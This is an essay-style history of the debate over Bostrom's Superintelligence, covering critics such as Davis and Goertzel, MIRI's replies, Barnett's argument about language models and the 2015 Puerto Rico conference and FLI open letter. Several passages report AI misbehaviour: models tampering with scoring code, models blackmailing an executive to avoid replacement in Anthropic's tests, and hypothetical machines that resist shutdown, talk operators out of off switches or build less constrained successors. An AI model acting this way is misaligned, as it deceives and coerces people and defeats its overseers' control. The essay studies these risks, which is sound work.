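Bostrom's case depends on the claim that it would be very hard to give a powerful machine a good goal, and few of the sceptics who spoke to the press challenged that claim. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, did so in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book from October 2014 that the journal Artificial Intelligence published under the same title in 2015. Davis (2014) argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand human morality, and that its makers could then simply tell it to behave morally. He also called the opening chapters, on the possible routes to superintelligence, the best survey of the subject he had seen.

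### Doubts about near-omnipotence

Davis began with the intelligence explosion. Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as a single quantity, and Davis thought the prediction of a quick move from human to superhuman intelligence depended heavily on this simplification. Bostrom had argued that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a mouse, so an AI that reached the idiot's level would soon reach Einstein's. Davis agreed that the two are close, but thought the last small step might still be hard, because researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the kinds of thinking everyone shares. He did not think faster hardware would change this, because a slower machine can do anything a machine ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long.

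MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* is the most detailed reply. MIRI pointed out that Bostrom had offered his equations only as illustrations and had never claimed that a superintelligence would be omnipotent. People are not omnipotent either, yet chimpanzees have no chance against them. MIRI also thought Davis had underrated speed. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

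Those figures count only thinking. Suppose a project takes a human team eleven months of thought and one month of laboratory work. A team that thinks a million times faster still needs the month in the laboratory, so it finishes only about twelve times sooner. MIRI conceded something like this in a note, which said that a machine would be easier to monitor if it had to wait for people to build a particle accelerator. Speed is therefore a good reason to expect machines to pull far ahead in mathematics or programming, but a weaker one in biology or manufacturing.

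Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew enormously during evolution before humans appeared, without giving any animal control of the planet. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be to people as people are to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were instead as an elephant is to a mouse. MIRI answered that the advantages Bostrom listed, such as speed and the ability to copy and edit software, are much larger than the differences between mammals' brains and of a different kind. That is a good reason to doubt Davis's comparison, but it does not show that Bostrom's is right.

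### An instruction from the admirable dead

Davis objected to Bostrom's argument that moral terms are hard to define for a computer because the definitions must eventually come down to operations on its memory. He thought this sounded like the 1960s arguments that machines could never think because they only manipulate registers. Bostrom had also compared the task with computer vision, which is notoriously complicated. But vision is a central problem of AI, and Bostrom assumed that someone would solve it on the way to superintelligence. Davis saw no reason to assume that ethics would remain unsolved.

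Davis considered an understanding of present-day ethics "actually one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine needs that understanding to follow a story. A superintelligence would also need it to manipulate people as skillfully as it does in Bostrom's own scenarios, because a manipulator who seems to have no morals puts people on their guard. Once a machine understands human morality, he wrote, it is hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult.

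To do this, he proposed that people choose a group of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the machine has read on the web, and instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They have to be dead so that the machine cannot change their minds, a precaution similar to Hibbard's idea of judging the future from the point of view of people today. The instruction works as a veto. If a machine with the goal of curing cancer considers kidnapping patients to experiment on, it predicts that the group would have disapproved and looks for another plan. The software agents that Weld and Etzioni described in 1994 needed a list of everything they must not harm, whereas Davis's machine would work this out from what it knew about people.

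Davis claimed only that this was a minimum standard, enough to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people. He admitted that nobody could use it until a machine had a very powerful understanding of the world, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions. He also rejected Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might find a better morality than ours. Such a machine might agree with the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels* that human beings are odious vermin, and replace them. Davis said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

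Many people admired by their contemporaries in 1700 accepted slavery, so a group drawn from that period might not veto one of the two outcomes Davis most wanted to prevent. Choosing better people would fix this, but the scheme's safety would then depend on the judgement of whoever chooses them.

In addition to the instruction, Davis wanted ordinary, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and he wanted every robot to have an internal off switch that it could not reach, perhaps attached to a small grenade. He was also willing to go further than most people who worried about superintelligence, and had no objection to rules, like those biologists drew up at Asilomar, that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence. But he didn't expect such rules to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

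### Understanding and motivation

MIRI called the review one of the more substantive critiques it had seen, and mainly disputed the step from understanding morality to following it. A person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them, and a machine could understand human morality in the same way. Davis's example of a skilled manipulator unintentionally supports this point, since a good con artist knows what his victims think is right.

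Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, had made a similar argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He called it logically incoherent to imagine that a machine built to be friendly would drug people to make them happy. He thought a machine so confused about happiness would never have become powerful. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave Bostrom's answer, that a machine can know what its makers meant without having the goal of doing it. He added that programmers have to write the goal before they or the machine understand human values well, and that the machine would keep this goal after its understanding improved.

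This reply doesn't fully answer Davis, who proposed telling the machine what to care about. MIRI asked when the programmers would tell it, using Gandhi as the admirable person. If they put the rule into an early, simple system, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and may get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the system understands English, it already has goals of some kind, and it will follow the rule only if those goals include following instructions in the sense people intend. They cannot safely ask it for help either, because they would first need to know that its advice was honest. MIRI thought nobody knew how to start this process with any confidence.

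MIRI also answered the comparison with vision. A machine that sees badly is less useful and less powerful, so its makers notice the fault and have good reason to correct it. A machine with slightly wrong values may be just as powerful as one with the right values. Developers might even be able to build a blind AI and have it solve vision later. So even if ethics is the easier problem, they could reach superintelligence without solving it. Companies have a commercial reason to correct bad behaviour that customers can see, but this doesn't help with faults that stay hidden.

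On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, one reader looked for loopholes in Davis's instruction. The machine might build a second AI with slightly weaker moral constraints. The admirable dead might have thought this foolish, but it is less clear that they would have thought it wrong. They also left no opinions about copies of human minds running on computers, or about tiny robots that give morphine to suffering wild animals, so the machine would have to guess their views and settle their disagreements. The off switch fails if the machine can talk its operator out of using it. Davis could fairly ignore the wild animals, since he wanted only to prevent extermination and slavery, but the second AI is a more serious problem because it could exterminate or enslave people.

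### Literal obedience as an engineering problem

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz took a position between Davis and Bostrom in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour, endangering everyone on the road. They named this kind of risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice and wrote that many stories of superintelligence out of control are variations on it.

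Like Davis, they thought the answer was for machines to understand what people mean. Any AI system that deals with people must reason about their intentions, judge whether most people would consider a request normal, and know when to stop and ask. But they treated this as work that engineers still had to do. They listed this problem with four other risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, and damage to jobs and wages. They thought researchers were already addressing the problem, and asked them and their funders to do more.

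They also suggested a second process that would watch the first and check that its behaviour matched the designers' intentions. The second process needs its own account of those intentions, which may also be wrong. If each process misses one dangerous action in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in 10,000. But if they learned from the same flawed examples and make the same mistakes, the second adds no protection. A reader on LessWrong objected, accurately as of 2015, that AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had gone wrong, and that the common sense these remedies required was far beyond existing technology.

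Dietterich and Horvitz were more sceptical about an intelligence explosion, which they thought conflicted with the known limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They did not spell the argument out, but Bostrom's example of a program that tries every possible proof shows how it might go. With five axioms, each extra line multiplies the number of possible sequences by five, so a computer a million times faster could search proofs only eight or nine lines longer. If improving an AI works the same way, making it much faster would make it only slightly more capable.

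The example shows the limits of brute force, though. Mathematicians find long proofs without trying every sequence, and better methods might allow machines to do the same. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the question formally and that machines designing machines "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They also observed that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous if people connect it to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules.

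A version of their article that circulated at the start of 2015 said that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to fact. By October they had removed that sentence. They now wanted deeper study of how superintelligence might lead to "even temporary losses of control", and thought computer scientists should investigate the possibility even if they judged the risk very small and remote. Horvitz (2024) wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than anyone's understanding of the principles behind them. That makes it harder to check whether a system behaves as its designers intended.

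### The minds people would build

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, agreed with Bostrom about much that other researchers rejected. He expected human-level AI within one or two decades and superintelligence soon afterwards. But he disputed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. In a long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) objected to the words "in principle". He pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, a person's head to turn spontaneously into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent machines are likely to have in practice.

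Goertzel had the same complaint about instrumental convergence. Bostrom claimed that a "wide range" of goals would lead a machine to preserve itself and gather resources, but did not say whether this meant 10 per cent of the minds people might build or 0.01 per cent. Goertzel thought that nobody knew enough to give a number, and that Bostrom kept treating what was "possible" as "likely". He noted that the book has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" but no equivalent chapter about utopia.

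Goertzel's strongest argument was that people will build, teach and work with AI minds, not pick one at random from all possible minds. He concluded that we can infer little about the minds that will exist from the fact that most possible minds care nothing for humans. He is right, and Bostrom nearly concedes the point in a footnote about the limits of the thesis. But a mind that is far from random can still have the wrong goal, and Russell's argument about variables missing from an objective concerns goals that people wrote with care.

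Goertzel thought perverse instantiation was mainly a fault of designs in which programmers give a machine an explicit quantity to maximise. A machine that absorbed human values by living among people might learn some wrong lessons, but he didn't expect it to make people smile by paralysing their faces. His sequel, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, turned this into a thesis. If people teach an AI their values through experience while its intelligence rises towards the human level, it will probably adopt them genuinely. If it then improves itself, its values will end up roughly where human values would if people enhanced their own brains. He conceded that he had proved neither claim, but considered both more solid than Bostrom's.

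One of Goertzel's arguments against instrumental convergence makes the second claim harder to believe. He imagined two machines that compete by building successors, one free to build anything and the other limited to machines that share its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably win, and competition would favour machines that do not protect their goals. If so, Bostrom was wrong to expect powerful machines to protect theirs, but the winners would not protect the values people had taught them either. Goertzel regarded an AI's first goals as scaffolding and accepted that advanced AIs would leave them behind, but someone who mainly wants humanity to survive has less reason to be relaxed about this.

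He also had a practical stake in the dispute. Bostrom had considered an international project so tightly controlled that its scientists might have to live in isolation, whereas OpenCog was an open-source project.

### What language models changed

For almost a decade, nobody could test Davis's proposal, because no machine understood biographies or moral language well enough. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer most everyday ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. That autumn, Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic.

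Matthew Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and thought it hard to make one care about them. But he thought MIRI had also considered it hard to write down a function that rates how good any outcome is. A machine that understands people's values doesn't supply such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked, and they are nearly as good as an average person's. Barnett therefore expected that people could soon use a model's answers as an adequate statement of human values, although they would still have to make a machine act on it.

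Barnett took his evidence from MIRI's own examples. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the *Fantasia* scene where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail such tests dramatically.

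Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because more had to go right at that stage. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to handle language so well so early.

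Another reader recalled that around 2007 people had assumed that only a superintelligence could extract human values, by which time it would be too late. In MIRI's reply to Davis, too, a simple machine gets its goal first and learns what "Gandhi" means afterwards. Language models reversed this order. They understood the word well before they could have taken over anything, so developers could train their behaviour after they had that understanding. Davis was right that moral understanding would arrive as a by-product of general progress, and MIRI's dilemma about timing became much weaker.

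One of Barnett's critics replied that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what is good. This would also give it access to human-level moral judgement, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is partly fair, but a language model, unlike a telephone service, can answer millions of such questions while another system is being built.

Soares made a more troublesome objection. He thought a statement of human values has to hold up when a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest on it, which is much more demanding than answering ethical questions as well as a person does. Suppose a model judges plans well but gives a perfect score to one harmful plan in 10,000, and no good plan scores quite so high. The chance that a machine finds one of the misjudged plans, and so prefers it, depends on how many it considers:

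| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

The same judge is therefore quite safe for a machine that considers a few plans but almost useless for one that searches widely. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand judgement better than a human's, and noted that Yudkowsky himself had asked only for a machine that does not kill everyone. But the table also applies to that modest standard if the misjudged plans include lethal ones. It would not apply to a machine that asked people about any plan with a suspiciously high score, as Dietterich and Horvitz had recommended, provided the people could tell what was wrong with the plan.

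A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the argument, which he restated more simply. He said that around 2015 many people who wrote about AI safety expected a general AI to pursue its stated goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models generally do what their users intend. He is right about ordinary requests. A chatbot asked for paperclips does not behave like the AI in the paperclip factory. He did not claim that anyone had solved the problem of motivation.

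Some readers questioned whether understanding and motivation are as separate in these systems as MIRI assumed. If a model's only function is to produce the answers people want, predicting their preferences and satisfying them may be nearly the same thing, and it is unclear what evidence would show that the model only predicts them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a model can know what honesty means without being honest, but argues that because models learn such concepts so early in their development, the concepts are more likely to shape what the models come to want. This argument supports Goertzel's hope that a mind taught by people would resemble them, but does not guarantee it. Another reader thought models already cared about people's preferences to some degree, and that the real question was whether they would still care once they were much more capable.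 He wanted to see a model that users could not talk out of its rules.

### Acting on stated values

Experiments in 2025 found that some models stated good values but acted against them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June that some leading models cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed or scored their work. The same models could explain why this was wrong and said they would not do it.

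That month Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, a model managing a fictional company's email had access to emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of trials, and models from other companies often did the same. Some models made the threat even after writing in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical.

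Anthropic had designed the story to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The tests therefore do not measure how often models behave like this at work. But they do show that a real system can understand a moral rule and still break it, whereas Davis saw no technical difficulty in getting a system to follow a rule it understood. The researchers also tried adding direct orders, much like the one Davis had proposed, including an order not to use people's private affairs as leverage. These orders reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

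## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of January 2015

Most of the argument over Bostrom's book took place in essays, reviews and interviews, where the two sides rarely had to answer each other directly. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers and people who feared superintelligence together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". On 11 January, FLI released an open letter about AI research. Thousands of people signed it, including some who had dismissed warnings about superintelligence or soon would.

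### A meeting for researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old and existed to reduce catastrophic risks, so it could easily have attracted only people who already agreed with it. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI: Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman, Shanahan, DeepMind's three founders, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The other two were the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Nobody on the committee came from Bostrom's institute or MIRI. Horvitz and Norvig do not appear in the participants' list or among the names under the group photograph, so they may have supported the meeting without attending.

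Popular Science reported in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the organisers had planned the meeting for at least six months without announcing it, and that they invited no journalists. The Chatham House Rule normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. FLI adopted a stricter version, under which nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore admit to being worried without appearing in sensational news stories. The speakers' slides are public but the discussions are not, so there is almost no record of how the audience answered Russell or Bostrom.

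The caption to the group photograph lists 79 people, ten of whom worked for Bostrom's institute or MIRI. The rest included AI researchers, economists, lawyers, investors, Google's general counsel and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Ng, Brooks and Etzioni are not in the photograph or the participants' list. Bostrom's best-known critics therefore did not hear his case at the conference, and those who signed the letter did so without having attended.

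### The programme

The conference had four themes, and participants could discuss two of them, jobs and the law, without taking a position on superintelligence. For the session on law, the organisers observed that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, the manufacturers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. The two sessions closest to the subject of Bostrom's book took up most of Sunday 4 January.

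| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? |
| Speakers | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Dileep George (Vicarious), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Panellists included | Joscha Bach (MIT), Francesca Rossi (Padua), Richard Mallah (Cambridge Semantics), Richard Sutton (Alberta) | Shane Legg (DeepMind), Murray Shanahan (Imperial College), Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI) |

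The organisers asked the morning speakers to leave machines' goals and ethics until the afternoon, so a researcher could discuss human-level AI as a purely technical problem. Mitchell did so in his slides, *Raising a Computer*. He described NELL, a program that had been reading the web continuously since January 2010. It had collected 90 million candidate beliefs and learned rules, such as that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays that team's sport. His list of what NELL still lacked, and what he planned to add, included goals, subgoals and reflection on its own skills. Mitchell did not discuss risk, but Bostrom's argument is about what happens when a very capable system has these features.

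The listed speakers and panellists for the afternoon session on an intelligence explosion included none of the idea's prominent critics. Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, attended the conference but sat on the panel about jobs. Selman was the only one of the session's four speakers with a career in mainstream AI research, though Legg and Shanahan joined him for the panel.

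### When participants expected human-level AI

Sutton's slides gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040. FLI later wrote, in an introduction to AI risk on its website, that AI researchers polled at the conference had given an average answer of 2045 for when human-level AI would be at least 50 per cent likely, though some had guessed hundreds of years. Bostrom's slides for the Sunday session, *The Road Ahead*, showed combined medians from earlier surveys of other groups, which were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

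Participants also gave very different accounts of what experts thought. Selman told Popular Science that month that the mainstream AI community expected human-level intelligence in 10 or 20 years. He said he did not mean every aspect of intelligence, and gave speech and vision as examples of what might reach the human level. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2015) that most experts thought general intelligence was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. The summary of a later research grant in Kumar's *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (2016) omits Selman's qualification and reports him as saying that people in the field believe human-level AI will arrive within one or two decades. "Human-level" could thus describe a good speech recogniser or a machine that can do most human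 work.

### What Russell, Selman and Bostrom said

Russell spoke to the whole conference on the first morning. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he compared AI researchers with the literary theorists in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, who are confused when someone asks what would follow if they were right. Much of the rest followed his Edge reply, including the argument about variables missing from an objective. He said that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent, but that a non-negligible chance of it in the medium term was reason enough to start work. He warned that the field might be "running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history".

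Russell also doubted some of the proposed remedies. Engineers could seal a machine off from the world, but a completely sealed machine would be useless. They could use one superintelligent machine to check the design of another, but this helps only if checking a decision is easier than making it. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a plan for a country's economy requires foreseeing the plan's consequences, which is most of the work of making a good plan.

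Russell cited the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 to answer the objection that nobody can control research. Selman, speaking the next day, thought AI researchers could not simply copy that precedent. Even so, the two did not disagree about what to do. Russell said the goal was not to stop AI research, and Selman recommended Russell's idea of designing systems to be friendly.

Selman thought that combining existing methods of perception, learning and planning would be a "game changer", but that language and common sense remained two big unknowns. He illustrated them with a sentence from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Readers can only tell that "it" means the table if they know that Styrofoam is weak. Computers were bad at this in 2015, but the chatbots of 2023 could usually do it, which weakened one of Selman's main reasons for uncertainty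 about the pace of progress.

Bostrom's slides were more practical than his reputation in the press suggested. He wanted theoretical progress on the control problem, more trust between AI developers and people working on safety, and "hirable safety experts" whom serious AI projects would want to employ. He did not ask for a ban or a pause, but he proposed a Common Good Principle, under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, though companies could still make money along the way. Hardly any university computer science departments worked on the subject yet. His list of places where the research might be done named four existing institutes concerned with catastrophic risk, including his own, and put question marks after Berkeley, MIT and Harvard.

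Bostrom set out three steps that should come before any action: recognise that a problem exists, recognise that it is not trivial, and care enough about "humanity's cosmic endowment", meaning everything that people and their descendants might do with the resources of the universe. Most AI researchers had no particular interest in the third, but a person who accepts the first two can still work on the control problem because they want machines to function properly, and the open letter appealed to that motive.

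### What the letter asked for

A participant from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded that the letter circulated at the conference. The full text, on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The signatories describe intelligence as, roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, which is close to Russell's wording on Edge two months earlier. They say that AI is progressing steadily, that even small improvements are now worth large sums of money, and that AI might help end disease and poverty. They therefore think it important to avoid "potential pitfalls", which they do not name.

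The letter's signatories recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They conclude that this work is important and timely, and that researchers can begin on concrete parts of it today.

The four-paragraph letter does not mention superintelligence, human-level AI, extinction or a loss of control, and it does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". Its closest link to Bostrom's subject is a reference to AAAI's 2008–09 panel, which had discussed an intelligence explosion.

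The letter's clause about AI systems doing what we want applies equally to a superintelligence and to a car that brakes for the wrong things, so almost no engineer could object to it. Bostrom's control problem is narrower because it covers only machines more capable than their makers.

The signatories are more critical of the field in one sentence, where they say that AI research has so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". A planning program, for example, searches for the best way to reach a goal without examining whether the goal is good. Russell had made the same complaint on Edge. Readers who knew his argument would recognise it here, but others could easily miss it.

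### The attached research priorities

Superintelligence does appear in the longer document attached to the letter. AAAI's journal, AI Magazine, published a version of that document in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), and also printed the open letter as a letter to the editor. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. The paper separates short-term questions from long-term ones. The short-term half covers employment, law, weapons and privacy as well as computer science. Both halves address the same four technical problems: verification, validity, security and control.

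Verification asks, "Did I build the system right?" An engineer tries to prove a statement of this form:

if the environment satisfies *φ*, then the system's behaviour satisfies *ψ*

For a self-driving car, *φ* might be that the road is dry and the brakes work, and *ψ* that the car always stops before it reaches an obstacle. Programmers had already proved such statements about seL4, a small operating system kernel. AI is harder because designers know less about the environment, and because a system that learns will change after they build it. The proof for the car also wouldn't apply on an icy road, because *φ* would be false there.

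The long-term version concerns machines that redesign themselves. If a machine tries to prove that its successor will reason correctly, and the successor uses the same rules of logic, the machine must in effect prove that its own rules are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This problem affects designs like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could avoid it.

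Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, and the robot can also empty its container. Suppose the floor has 10 grams of dirt and the robot earns one point per gram. If it cleans the floor once, it earns 10 points. If it then tips the dirt out and collects it again, it earns another 10, so ten rounds earn it 100. An engineer could prove that this robot maximises the dirt it collects. The remedy is to reward a clean floor instead.

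Russell and colleagues pointed out, however, that "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definitions, so there is no straightforward proof that a system which meets the new requirement will do good. This is a serious limit on Russell's hope for provable alignment, and he seems to have been aware of it in San Juan, where his slide proposed "Provably* beneficial* AI", with asterisks after the first two words.

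In the long term, the same mistake would do more harm because systems would be more capable. Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write human preferences out in full. Even encoding the law literally would be beyond existing techniques, and the result would work badly because legislators expect people to apply laws flexibly. Russell and colleagues also cited Bostrom on the problem that a very capable system trained by rewards could take control of the reward signal. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.

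Security at first means keeping hackers out, and later also means containing the AI system itself. On containment, Russell and colleagues cited Bostrom for the idea of designing an AI and its container together, so that engineers can use what they know about the weaknesses of one to improve the other.

Control covers what to do if all this fails: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In the short term, the problem is how a self-driving car should hand the wheel back to its driver. In the long term, it is instrumental convergence. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off or given a different task. They also proposed studying goals of limited scope, and running experiments on simple systems to see when they start to acquire resources or protect themselves, which would test Bostrom's claim.

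"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, cited *Superintelligence* six times, always in its half on long-term research. Russell and colleagues discussed an intelligence explosion only at the end and did not say that one was likely. They introduced the idea through two cautious sources, the AAAI panel's report and Horvitz's outline of the Stanford study. They also quoted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to make autonomous agents safe. By signing the letter, Etzioni endorsed a research programme that drew on his own early work.

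Russell and colleagues justified long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. If insurance costs £300 a year and the house is worth £300,000, the policy breaks even on average if the annual chance of a fire is one in a thousand. People know roughly how often houses burn, but nobody had comparable figures for AI. An insurer also pays whenever there is a fire, whereas research helps only if it succeeds, and Ng doubted that early work on superintelligence would. The comparison therefore supports spending a modest amount on research but doesn't establish how much.

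### Who signed

The first announcement, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), counted more than 70 signatories. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000. Russell and colleagues put the number at nearly 7,000, and the counter on FLI's page later reached 11,251. The later totals are a poor measure of support among AI researchers because they also include many people from outside the field.

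Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the letter, as did Norvig, Hassabis, Legg, Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Dietterich, who was president of AAAI. Other signatories included Moshe Vardi, the editor of *Communications of the ACM*; Ilya Sutskever, then at Google; and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of Nvidia. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking signed, and so did Etzioni, who had dismissed the popular fear of AI only a month earlier, and Goertzel, whose critical review of the book came out later that year. FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include Ng, Brooks, Jordan or Davis.

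### The headlines

The press mostly presented the letter as a warning. World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) named Musk and Hawking as signatories, then immediately turned to stories of machines conquering humanity. McMillan's Wired report, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), began with Musk on stage discussing an intelligence explosion. Even CIO, which ran a calm headline, reported that the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that does not appear in the letter.

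Popular Science accused CNET and the BBC of turning a dry open letter into a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in research. Neither had interviewed anyone who had worked on it. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was also alarmed by the coverage. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible, but the press had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. FLI's announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), nevertheless listed the CNET and BBC stories as examples of media coverage, without comment.

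The journalists had misreported the text, but they were right about the interests of the people behind it. FLI's founders had created it because they worried about catastrophes, and the attached document discusses superintelligence. A few days after the letter came out, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research, to be distributed by FLI, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject.

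Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, drew attention to the document's questions about weapons law. It also complained that the press had published few serious reviews.

### What a signature meant

People who took the letter as proof that AI researchers agreed about the risk had some evidence for this view. Anyone who signed could see that the organiser was worried about catastrophe and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the first signatories. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, vigorously contested critics' description of its concerns as "anti-AI". A researcher who found the subject ridiculous or harmful had good reason not to sign.

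But within weeks, several signatories made it clear that they were not endorsing a warning about superintelligence. In March, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* quoted three of them. Dileep George, who had spoken at the conference, said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. LeCun stressed how difficult human-level AI would be. Bengio said people in his field worried instead about the fear-mongering, because it might drive away students and investors or lead some disturbed person to attack researchers. In November, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom reported that Etzioni had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

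Selman, who had helped with both documents, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the public. He said superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should study whether superintelligence was feasible, much as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Russell, who had organised the conference with him, thought the field needed to change how it defined itself, and the letter's wording was compatible with both views.

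Broad wording makes a signature weak evidence of what the signatory believes. Suppose that half the researchers who read the letter thought superintelligence was a serious risk, and that 90 per cent of them signed, along with 80 per cent of the others. About 53 per cent of the signatories would then take the risk seriously, compared with 50 per cent of all readers. If a letter about extinction had instead attracted 60 per cent of the worried researchers and 5 per cent of the rest, it would have had far fewer signatories, but about 92 per cent of them would have taken the risk seriously.

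The second reading, that people signed because the wording was broad, therefore fits the evidence better, at least for the well-known sceptics. The broad wording did not make the letter empty or dishonest, because its signatories agreed that making AI do what people want was a research problem in its own right and that work on it should start now. Ng might have accepted this for self-driving cars but not for superintelligence. The AAAI panel had already recommended research on unexpected behaviour in 2009, so the idea was not new. The letter added thousands of names and a published list of problems, and a young researcher who wanted to work on one of them could now point to the support of LeCun and Hinton.

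Hinton and Bengio changed their minds only in 2023, eight years after they signed the open letter. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton then told a conference he wished he had a simple solution but was not sure one existed, and that Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. Russell, Hinton and Bengio all signed a statement that FLI published in 2025, which was much harder for a sceptic to sign than the 2015 letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

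## Grants and technical papers on misspecified objectives

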